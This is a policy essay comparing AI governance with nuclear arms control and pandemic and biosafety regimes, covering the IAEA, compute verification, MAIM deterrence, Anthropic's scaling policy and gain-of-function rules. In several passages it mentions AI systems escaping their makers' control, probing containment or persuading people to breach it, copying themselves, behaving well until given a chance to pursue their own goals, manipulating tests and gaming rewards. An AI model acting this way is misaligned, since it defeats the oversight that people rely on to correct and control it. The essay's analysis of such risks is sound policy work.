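The Manhattan Project was first justified by fear of a German bomb. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash program to build one, because his advisers thought it would take three or four years and come too late for the war, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts. American leaders could not have known that at the time, but by late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because the reason for his work had gone, but hardly anyone followed him. Officials who cite the project as a reason to race China might conclude that they need to find out how fast China is progressing, and decide beforehand what they would do if its progress proved slow.

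The benefit of winning a race is also less clear for AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, argue that nuclear weapons have binary value, since even an old and crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If they are right, an AI race has no finish line. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception by giving its creator a lasting lead, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. This is a large concession, because advocates of an AI Manhattan Project hope for a decisive lead. The nuclear precedent offers them little encouragement, since the American monopoly lasted four years and did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe.

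Hendrycks and colleagues accept the nuclear comparison but reject a Manhattan Project for AI. They picture a compound in the American desert that houses chips and researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. Satellites would see the compound, and China would have strong reason to attack or sabotage it before it succeeded. The original Manhattan Project, by contrast, was out of Germany's reach, and the Soviet Union was an ally, though its spies knew a good deal about the project.

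Hendrycks and colleagues recall that some Manhattan Project scientists feared the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the calculated risk was lower. In an AI race, Hendrycks and colleagues fear, governments might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. A more basic difference is that the physicists could calculate their risk from known laws, while nobody can yet do the same for the chance that a new AI system will escape its makers' control.

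Gibbons sees a resemblance between the heads of AI companies and an American president, who can launch nuclear weapons on his own authority. Each company head can decide to release a model that may harm millions. She finds the comparison useful as a warning against leaving so much to one person, but objects that a model does its harm after release and through other people. Her objection is right about misuse but less convincing about misaligned AI, since a company could lose control of an unreleased system that it was using internally for research. For that danger, the decision to train a system may matter more than the decision to release it, and one executive can make both.

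### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written by a committee that included Oppenheimer, proposed that no country should own the means of making a bomb. The committee doubted that inspecting national plants would work, because much of the equipment for nuclear power can also be used to make weapons, and inspectors would always be guessing about intentions. It wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. If a country then built its own enrichment plant, the plant's existence would prove a violation, whatever its purpose.

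The American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. It added punishments that no great power could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, answered that the United States should give up its bombs first and the controls could come later.

Hatz cites explanations for the failure from the works she reviews, including growing Cold War hostility, fears for sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. The order of the steps seems to have mattered most. During the transition, the United States would have kept its bombs while the Soviet Union had only a promise that they would be given up. Afterwards, the Americans would still have known how to build them.

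An international project to develop AI would face a milder form of this problem, because China already has strong AI companies, while the Soviet Union was starting from almost nothing. Chinese leaders would still see any plan that froze the present ranking much as Soviet leaders saw Baruch's. An international project would also have to take work away from private companies, whereas in 1946 the American government already owned everything it was offering to give up. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, as the modern counterpart of Baruch's plan, and say it has attracted less interest from policymakers than a national project.

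The reasoning of the original report may be more useful than the plan. If governments allowed the largest training runs only at one jointly operated site, a large run anywhere else would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Inspectors would still have to find the hardware to detect such a run, but they would not have to examine anyone's software.

Hatz also reports a more hopeful reading by the researchers Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe. They point out that between 1944 and 1951, serious people discussed giving up national control of the most powerful weapon in history, which would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. The bombing of Hiroshima was a major reason for this, and AI has had no comparable shock.

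### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them now, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. In a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the treaty as a three-part bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised never to seek them. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, under inspection. The five states that had already tested a weapon agreed to work towards disarmament.

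Conditions not written into the treaty helped support the bargain. American allies such as West Germany and Japan could go without the bomb partly because the United States had promised to defend them. By the late 1960s, according to a study in Hatz's review, the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and had a common interest in preventing other countries from getting the bomb. According to the same study, governments are unlikely to reach a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

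The United States and China share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, and Hendrycks and colleagues base the "nonproliferation" part of their strategy on that interest. They would track chips, protect model weights from theft and have companies screen for malicious users. It is much harder to see what the leading states could offer other countries. "Chips for Peace", a proposal modelled on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, would share the benefits of AI among countries that regulate it and restrict supplies to those that don't. Panda calls finding such a bargain "a tall task".

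Horowitz and Kahn think the difficulty is more fundamental, because AI is useful for nearly everything. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so a country that accepted limits on nuclear technology gave up relatively little. A country that accepted limits on AI might be giving up its future growth. A treaty could address this by covering only the most capable systems, just as states that joined the nuclear treaty gave up bombs but kept their reactors and physics departments. But engineers can tell a bomb from a reactor, while an AI treaty would need a limit on capability that is revised every year or so.

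The IAEA's part in the bargain is to inspect. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count it, seal it, film it and take samples. They aim to detect a missing "significant quantity", about 8 kilograms of plutonium, in time for other governments to react.

An AI inspectorate could miss secret work, or it could find violations that no government is willing to stop. Nuclear inspection has failed in both ways. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists pursued a secret weapons programme in other buildings. The agency later gained wider rights to look for undeclared work. In North Korea, inspectors' samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea eventually left the Non-Proliferation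 Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, because no government was willing to do what stopping it would have required.

A less obvious problem with an "IAEA for AI" is that the agency does not restrain the leading powers. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticises people in AI for often confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA inspects countries to confirm that their civilian programmes are civilian, while arms control treaties let rivals check each other's weapons under negotiated rules. The Soviet and American arsenals grew to tens of thousands of warheads while the IAEA was working as intended, and only arms control treaties limited them.

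Someone who mainly fears that American and Chinese companies will build a misaligned system while racing each other should study arms control. The IAEA is a better model for stopping the technology from spreading to others. The framework that António Guterres called for in November 2026 could lead to either approach. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists meeting doubted that anyone could build an AI version of the whole non-proliferation system and preferred to start with small agreements and exchanges between experts.

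### Chips, uranium and files that anyone can copy

Arms control agreements and IAEA inspections both depend on having physical items to count. For AI, the item usually proposed is the advanced chip, which would be a chokepoint as enriched uranium is for nuclear weapons. The comparison seems weaker for model weights, which are digital files that can be copied.

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
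|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of its presence | Radiation; traces on surfaces | Sales records; large buildings with heavy power use | Almost none |
| Source | Enrichment plants and reactors | A few companies, chiefly in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the US | One training run, then any copy |
| Dangerous amount | Kilograms, fixed by physics | Changes as methods improve | One file |
| Making a second one | Needs as much material again | Needs another factory slot | Takes minutes or hours |
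| Peaceful uses | Power, medicine, research | Most of modern computing | Most of what people do with AI |

Production of advanced chips is concentrated, which should make them easier to control. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn nevertheless deny that chips are "excludable", meaning that a supplier can keep others from getting them. They point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China and expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually. Both points are fair, but nuclear controls slowed the spread of the bomb even though the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can buy time, so part of the disagreement is over how much delay would justify the controls.

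A more serious difference is that no fixed amount of computing makes an AI system dangerous. Panda observes that the IAEA knows from physics roughly how much uranium or plutonium makes a bomb, and that this amount doesn't change much. The computing needed for a dangerous AI system depends on data, training methods and design as well as chips. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a legal limit would have to fall to a ninth of its original level within two years to keep the same systems under control. Each time the limit fell, many more data centres would come under inspection.

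Training a leading model occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months, but the result is a file of weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized drive. Lennart Heim, Girish Sastry and others who advocate control through computing hardware accept, as Hatz reports, that this portability has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine their approach. Hardware controls can still limit what people do with a stolen model, because a thief needs chips to run it, and a great many to run it at the scale of a large company.

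Companies also release model weights to the public. In a recent Foreign Affairs essay on the trouble with the nuclear analogy, Panda and Christopher LaRoche object that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to the public release of a powerful system that anyone can use and improve. Atoms for Peace is perhaps the best reply. From the 1950s, the United States and its allies spread reactors, training and formerly secret research around the world for peaceful purposes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor from Canada, using American heavy water. Supplier countries then tightened their exports, but the parallel fails here because a company cannot restrict weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. The objection is much weaker for models that companies run on their own servers, since they can withdraw those.

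Mauricio Baker, whose study of nuclear verification Hatz summarises, gives the main argument for optimism. Baker thinks the problem could become no harder than ones nuclear negotiators have managed before, if governments concentrate on things they can check, such as chips, and develop the methods and institutions in advance. The nuclear record offers some support. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles. A Soviet factory that had assembled one of the banned missiles went on making a permitted one that looked much like it from outside. American inspectors lived by the gates for years and used an imaging machine on the containers coming out, without needing to understand everything the factory did.

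Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes what an equivalent of nuclear inspection might look like for AI. The United States and China would agree to declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of computing on specified chips. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large data centres would keep records that show any tampering. A joint technical office would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if they didn't match. The two governments would decide beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. The chips themselves might produce cryptographic proof of how they were used without revealing the details of the training.

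This agreement would only provide warning, without capping what either side built. The records would cover how much computing went into a model but not what goals it had acquired. Daley also assumes that both countries value warning enough to accept some monitoring, though a government confident of a decisive lead would have no reason to sign.

Even when governments are willing, verification raises political problems that better technology doesn't remove. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Americans were asking for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers came from political judgments about how much doubt each government would accept and how much spying it feared. The treaty signed that summer didn't cover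 underground tests, the kind that needed inspection, and the two countries carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it.

Daley thinks AI makes this trade-off worse. The access that reassures one side also exposes the other's secrets, such as how far its research has got. Hiding those details leaves more doubt about cheating. AI tools for analysing the records would reveal more violations but also more secrets. Domestic opponents of the agreement could use any remaining doubt to demand further access. Baker may well be right that engineers can solve the technical problems. But Panda, who knows the nuclear side well, says the main obstacles on that side were always political and expects the same for AI.

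### Mutual deterrence and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to rely on treaties, which they expect states to break unless someone can threaten force. They turn instead to mutual assured destruction. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, explains how that doctrine works: if both sides have nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike, neither can attack without expecting devastating retaliation. The AI version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The argument goes like this:

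1. A state starts a project to build superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals expect to suffer either way. If the state controls the system, it may dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger.
3. The rivals can find the project, because large data centres are visible and companies are open to espionage.
4. They can also stop it, by secretly degrading the training, by an open cyberattack or, in the last resort, by bombing the data centres.
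5. The state foresees this and does not try, and since its rivals face the same threat, they don't either.

The paper argues that something like this already exists, because sabotage is relatively easy and the motives for it are plain. Governments could make it more stable by saying clearly which actions would bring which response, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see inside them.

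The argument is attractive partly because it covers misaligned AI as well as conquest. China would have reason to stop a reckless American project even if it were sure the Americans meant no harm. But this kind of deterrence can influence only governments, and would do nothing about a system that had already escaped their control.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and none has had to carry out that threat in eighty years. MAIM requires a state to act first, based on what it thinks a rival is about to achieve. Preventive attacks are closer precedents, and the paper cites two that were considered but never carried out. Bertrand Russell suggested striking the Soviet Union before it became too strong, and American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear programme. China tested its first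 bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq put more effort into a secret programme. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Unlike the United States and China, Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

A state would also need to know when a rival had crossed the line. An incoming missile is hard to mistake, but evidence of a new weapon can be disputed. Panda recalls that American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, but analysts still argued over what they meant, and President Truman seemed for years not to believe in the Soviet bomb. Progress towards superintelligence leaves no airborne traces, and every large data centre has ordinary uses. A state might therefore strike too early out of fear or fail to notice a rival's progress until too late.

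Another difficulty for *Superintelligence Strategy* is that MAIM requires each side to leave its most valuable AI project open to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missile attacks would be left as a threat, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. In the nuclear case, by contrast, missile submarines made deterrence steadier because neither side could destroy the other's, so neither had to fire early. Yet *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for much tighter security to keep terrorists from stealing model weights, which will probably keep out some saboteurs too.

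A large lead in AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Pimpale warns that it might let one country find and destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues share this concern and mention sensors that could locate submarines and mobile launchers. If a lead in AI can cancel a rival's deterrent, the rival has a strong reason to prevent the lead, which supports the paper's claim about motives. It also means that MAIM would have to work in a crisis where nuclear powers no longer trust their own arsenals to protect them.

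### The nuclear order in 2026

People who cite nuclear governance as a model usually have its better decades in mind. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. That spring, the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row, ostensibly over language about Iran. According to Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the United States, China and Russia all want to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons.

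Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, points out that much survives, including the treaty and the taboo against using the weapons. But she finds the longer record more discouraging for AI. She argues that states have often given up weapons they no longer needed, but almost never weapons they still valued. This suggests that a treaty requiring governments to abandon their most advanced AI would have little chance while they still expected to gain from it. States have, however, accepted limits on weapons they valued highly, as the United States and Russia did under New START, which lasted fifteen years.

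In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governments should first get AI under control at home, since a grand international agreement is so unlikely. Nuclear history partly supports this view. Congress put American nuclear work under a civilian commission in 1946, more than twenty years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a government that cannot inspect its own laboratories has little to offer a foreign inspector. However, national rules may look like unilateral restraint to anyone who believes there is an AI race, and the Manhattan Project comparison encourages that belief.

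Rivals have sometimes cooperated on safety without settling their larger disputes. Jeffrey Ding, another of the researchers in Hatz's review, studied American attempts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple ideas were fairly easy to share. More complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because explaining how a safeguard works can reveal how the weapon works. AI companies and governments that want to share methods for controlling a powerful system will have to decide how much about the system to reveal.

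## The pandemic precedent: laboratory containment, surveillance and emergency response

People who compare AI to a pandemic may be thinking of either a laboratory or an outbreak. If developing AI is like working with dangerous pathogens, governments should require containment, review risky experiments before they start and sometimes halt a whole line of research. If harm from AI is like a spreading disease, governments should watch for early cases, stockpile supplies and prepare emergency powers. Either comparison could hold without the other. The fear that someone will use AI to make a biological weapon is separate because it concerns misuse and involves no analogy.

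### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. American laboratories choose a level by considering how the microbe infects people, how ill it makes them, whether a vaccine or treatment exists and what the experiment involves. A hospital can test blood containing HIV at level 2, for example, but growing the virus in industrial quantities calls for level 3.

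Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It included AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which the company modelled loosely on the biosafety levels.

| Level | Typical microbe | Laboratory precautions | AI system at that level in the 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing, open benches | No serious risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program |
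| 2 | Salmonella | Restricted access, cabinets for work that makes splashes or droplets | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little practical help to an attacker |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Inward airflow, two sets of self-closing doors | Much more help to an attacker than a search engine, or some ability to act on its own |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Suits with their own air supply, an isolated zone | Left undefined |

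The policy consisted of if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a later review. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, the company would have to apply stricter safeguards. The policy did some good. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and it activated the protections in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original.

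Anthropic found it much harder to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long trial in a working laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish. Microbiologists rarely have this problem, because a pathogen such as tuberculosis has a long record of infections and the bacteria a laboratory grows next year will behave much like this year's.

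Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, uses ASLs only to describe the safeguards on existing models. For future models, it replaces fixed lists of controls, which it describes as "overly rigid", with the argument a developer should be able to make. For instance, a company that relies heavily on an AI system capable of sabotage should be able to make a strong argument that the system will not do anything that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

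Anthropic has also changed its promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot show that the risk is contained.

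Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, since the world may be no safer if one developer stops while less careful ones carry on. But a university laboratory cannot drop a biosafety rule because a rival ignores it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, makes its biosafety guidelines a condition of its grants (NIH, 2026). A university cannot revise those guidelines when it opens a level 3 laboratory, whereas Anthropic writes, interprets and revises its own levels. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued, and may well be right, that few employees could steal a model and that outsiders were more likely to get round its safeguards than to steal the weights.

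Containment also means something different for AI. A virus escapes through a torn glove or a faulty filter, but a capable misaligned system might look for a gap in its containment or persuade someone to make one. Scientists can still study a virus inside a sealed room, whereas an AI company earns nothing from a model that nobody can access.

### Gain-of-function research and whether review binds

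Fixed containment levels suit microbes that scientists already know. AI developers are more like scientists who do gain-of-function research, because both make things whose dangers nobody has measured yet. Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily.

In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, whose infections resemble those in humans. Defenders of the work said it would help health agencies recognise dangerous mutations in the wild. Critics said that a leak could start the pandemic the research was supposed to prevent. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such experiments for about a year, and journals published both papers.

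An open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems listed gain-of-function research among the technologies that society had already paused. The best example of such a pause began in October 2014, when the White House stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause was effective, as shown by two projects described in *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a report from ASPR, the preparedness arm of the US health department. Both had passed scientific review in 2013, but the pause covered them and their money went to other work.

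In 2017 the department replaced the pause with a review framework. If a funding agency such as NIH thought a proposal would create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, it was supposed to refer the proposal to a committee. The committee's recommendation was not binding, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The committee reviewed four projects over the life of the framework, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, and two of them were the ones from 2013.

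A total of four could mean that scientists seldom propose such work, or that agencies seldom refer it for review. One case suggests that a failure to refer was at least part of the reason. NIH helped to fund research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through the American organisation EcoHealth Alliance. NIH did not refer the project, on the grounds that nobody had shown that these viruses infect people. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original, and NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. The viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to have become it. A review that starts only when a funder recognises the danger will tend to miss experiments that turn out worse than anyone expected. An AI review that relied on developers to predict which training runs were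 dangerous would have the same weakness.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, goes further by ending federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a microbe more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Borderline proposals go to a single independent review body. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

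Researchers still classify their own work, but they must now do so in writing, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals they declare safe. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly seems to cross the line must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants, as well as eligibility for new ones for up to five years.

The main complaint about the policy is that it is vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls, says it could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). The American Society for Microbiology would rather have the government pay for safer facilities and training (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Forty projects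 that the government suspended in 2025 are still suspended, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

The policy is vague partly by design, because it is meant to replace a list-based approach with a risk-based one. Anthropic had abandoned its own lists five months earlier. Lists go out of date, but a scientist can check whether a planned experiment is on one. Without a list, a lot depends on who judges the risk. For pathogens, an independent body will advise the funding agency. Anthropic's outside reviewers can publish criticism of its risk reports, but the company's own officials approve its decisions about training and release.

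For AI, the most important limit of the pathogen policy is that it works only through federal funding. The policy "strongly encouraged" laboratories without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and noted that stopping their research would take an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* had already pointed out that privately funded and foreign research might escape American rules. This gap is tolerable in academic virology because so many laboratories depend on grants, but frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers. The 2014 pause is good evidence that scientists will stop when their funder stops paying, but it provides little evidence about whether companies would stop when asked.

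### What makes an outbreak predictable

People who compare AI to an outbreak rather than a laboratory should first check whether AI has anything like the quantities that make outbreaks manageable. One is the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people an infected person infects when nobody is immune. For the original Covid-19 virus it was around 3. If a fraction *p* of the population becomes immune, each infected person infects, on average, only R₀ × (1 − *p*) others. The outbreak shrinks once that falls below 1, which happens when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/R₀, or two-thirds if R₀ is 3. Officials can therefore estimate how many people to vaccinate before they know much else about the disease.

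The incubation period is the time between infection and symptoms. For Covid-19 it was usually about five days and rarely more than fourteen, which is why many countries quarantined travellers for two weeks. Some diseases also spread before symptoms appear, which limits what isolating the sick can achieve. If a fraction θ of transmission happens before symptoms, and officials isolate every patient the moment symptoms appear, each case still infects R₀ × θ others. People with SARS, the related disease that spread from China in 2003, infected hardly anyone before falling ill. With R₀ at 3 and θ at 0.1, each case infects 0.3 others and the outbreak dies out. For Covid-19 θ was perhaps 0.4, which gives 1.2 with the same R₀, so the outbreak would keep growing even with perfect isolation of the sick.

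Some software has a reproduction rate, as a virus does. In 2003 a computer worm called Slammer at first doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds, and it reached most of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. A misaligned AI system that could copy itself onto new computers would also have a reproduction rate, but it would depend on the system's hacking skill, the defences it met and the supply of suitable chips, and it could change whenever the system changed its plans. Early cases would therefore be a less reliable basis for forecasting than they are in epidemiology, where a virus keeps behaving in roughly the same way.

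Many AI failures would come from a single source rather than spread from one system to another. When a company releases a model to millions of people, a fault in it reaches all of them at once, as illness does when sewage gets into a city's water. Epidemiologists call this a common-source outbreak. Contact tracing is little use against such an outbreak, but shutting off the source works quickly. For AI, that means withdrawing or repairing the model, which a company can do if the model runs on its own servers.

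Like an infection, a fault in an AI system may stay hidden for a time, but there is no typical delay to plan around. Two weeks of quarantine is enough for Covid-19 because biology limits how long the virus can take to cause symptoms. If an AI system behaved well until it saw a chance to pursue a goal of its own, a longer test would expose the fault only if the test seemed to offer that chance.

### Surveillance, drills and stockpiles

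Planning for an emergency takes less precise knowledge than forecasting one. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told agencies to test models for dangerous abilities but did not settle what the government would do if it found them. Wasil suggests copying features of the White House pandemic office that Congress created after Covid-19. An AI equivalent would decide in advance which agency does what, advise the president directly, work on international reporting of dangers and run drills. One drill might begin with a whistleblower revealing that a released model can develop a new biological weapon. Another might involve an AI system that starts to automate AI research and quickly produces more powerful systems that existing safeguards cannot control.

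Drills are worth borrowing from pandemic planning because they are useful even if AI does not resemble a disease. If officials discover in an exercise that nobody has the legal power to order a data centre to shut down, that is useful to know whatever the real emergency turns out to be.

Disease surveillance also has a fairly close counterpart in AI. Health agencies test sewage for viruses, which reveals infections that no doctor has reported. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development and to have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. Unlike the sewage results, which go to a public agency, these logs belong to the company.

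It is harder to find an AI equivalent for stockpiles. Masks help against almost any respiratory virus, so a government can buy them before it knows which one is coming. The nearest equivalents for AI may be clean backups of essential software and enough trained staff to run a hospital or a power grid without that software. These would help people recover from an AI failure but would not stop a system that was still doing damage.

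Wasil concedes that scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand frontier AI, and that biological threats have more in common with one another than AI threats do. What later happened to Wasil's two examples is another reason for caution. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and within months the pandemic office, then about two years old, had almost no staff.

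### Covid-19 and slow AI progress

AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna's *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) uses the pandemic to test the common hope that a slow takeoff would give governments time to learn from weaker systems, respond to warning signs and agree that there is a serious problem. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the world over several years rather than suddenly. On one definition, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Krakovna argues that governments had all these opportunities with Covid-19 and that most failed to take them.

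She thinks governments learned useful lessons from SARS but failed to generalise them to a virus with different properties. She cites Covid-19's spread without symptoms and its higher virulence. SARS was the deadlier disease, killing about a tenth of known patients, but she is right about the spread. Finding and isolating people with fevers had ended SARS, but the same approach missed many who were passing on Covid-19.

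Some governments avoided this failure. Taiwan, which SARS had hit hard, had a command centre ready and recorded seven Covid deaths in 2020. South Korea had changed its law after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, so that clinics could get new tests quickly. The best-prepared governments were often those with recent outbreaks of their own, much as Jervis would have predicted. This pattern suggests that governments may be poorly prepared for AI dangers that no country has yet experienced.

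Western governments had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020 many people dismissed the danger as "overblown". Krakovna writes that they sounded prudent while those who wanted early action seemed to be panicking, and she expects the same with AI. Early action has drawbacks, as the swine flu programme of 1976 showed, but buying masks was cheap. In a later comment Krakovna was a little more hopeful, because governments had reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. She also noted that the possibility that Covid-19 came from a laboratory had not yet led to any significant effort to ban gain-of-function research. The American prohibition came in the seventh year after the outbreak began.

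Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that AI problems would change less than pandemic problems had. Covid-19 brought difficulties that recent epidemics had not, such as worldwide competition for masks. Shah expected misalignment in more powerful AI systems to have worse effects but much the same underlying causes, so researchers could study those causes in weaker systems and fix them in advance. Most institutions took about two months to act on Covid-19, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick enough for a problem that developed over years. Shah also stressed prevention, since developers can avoid deploying a misaligned system, whereas nobody can prevent every new disease.

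Krakovna answered that anyone planning for a respiratory pandemic could have foreseen the shortage of masks. Another reader made a similar point about known problems. Shah agreed that novelty did not explain those failures, but kept the other two arguments. Another objection was that a virus nobody had heard of in November 2019 looks more like a sudden takeoff than a slow one. Krakovna replied that slow AI progress was better compared to the years of weak preparation before 2020, and progress over months to the response during 2020.

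Shah's claim about causes has some support, since systems far more capable than the boat-racing program of 2016 still find ways to score well without doing what their developers wanted. But SARS and Covid-19 also had nearly the same cause, and measures that had worked against SARS failed against Covid-19 because doctors could no longer tell who was infectious. Something similar could happen with AI. Anyone watching the boat could see it going round in circles, but version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and that much of the key evidence about the safety of highly capable systems could be suspect. Researchers might then understand what causes misalignment and still not know whether a particular system was misaligned. Shah's expectation that there will be years in which to decide also looks less secure now that Anthropic's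 laboratory trials cannot keep up with its models.

### Manheim's objections and the rules made since 2024

David Manheim, a researcher who has worked on both kinds of risk, argued in 2024 that the differences between biological risk and AI risk are more compelling than the similarities. A pathogen must attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences and are heavily studied. AI could do harm through computers, infrastructure, markets, courts or politics, and few of these are known to be robust. This is Manheim's strongest point, and it explains why a single countermeasure comparable to a vaccine is hard to imagine for AI.

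Manheim also compares how the two fields limit harm. Biology has well-funded health systems, decades of work on laboratory accidents and a treaty against biological weapons, while in 2024 the comparable work on AI was small and almost entirely theoretical. This describes AI fairly as it was then but overstates biology's safeguards. The weapons treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for nearly two decades after signing it. A government that modelled its AI policy on biosecurity could easily reproduce these gaps.

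Manheim's claims about standards are now the most out of date. He wrote that it was unclear what AI companies should report, that no body existed to receive reports and that nothing required companies to follow safety standards. Since then, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act have started to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, as Anthropic noted in February 2026. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published plans and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

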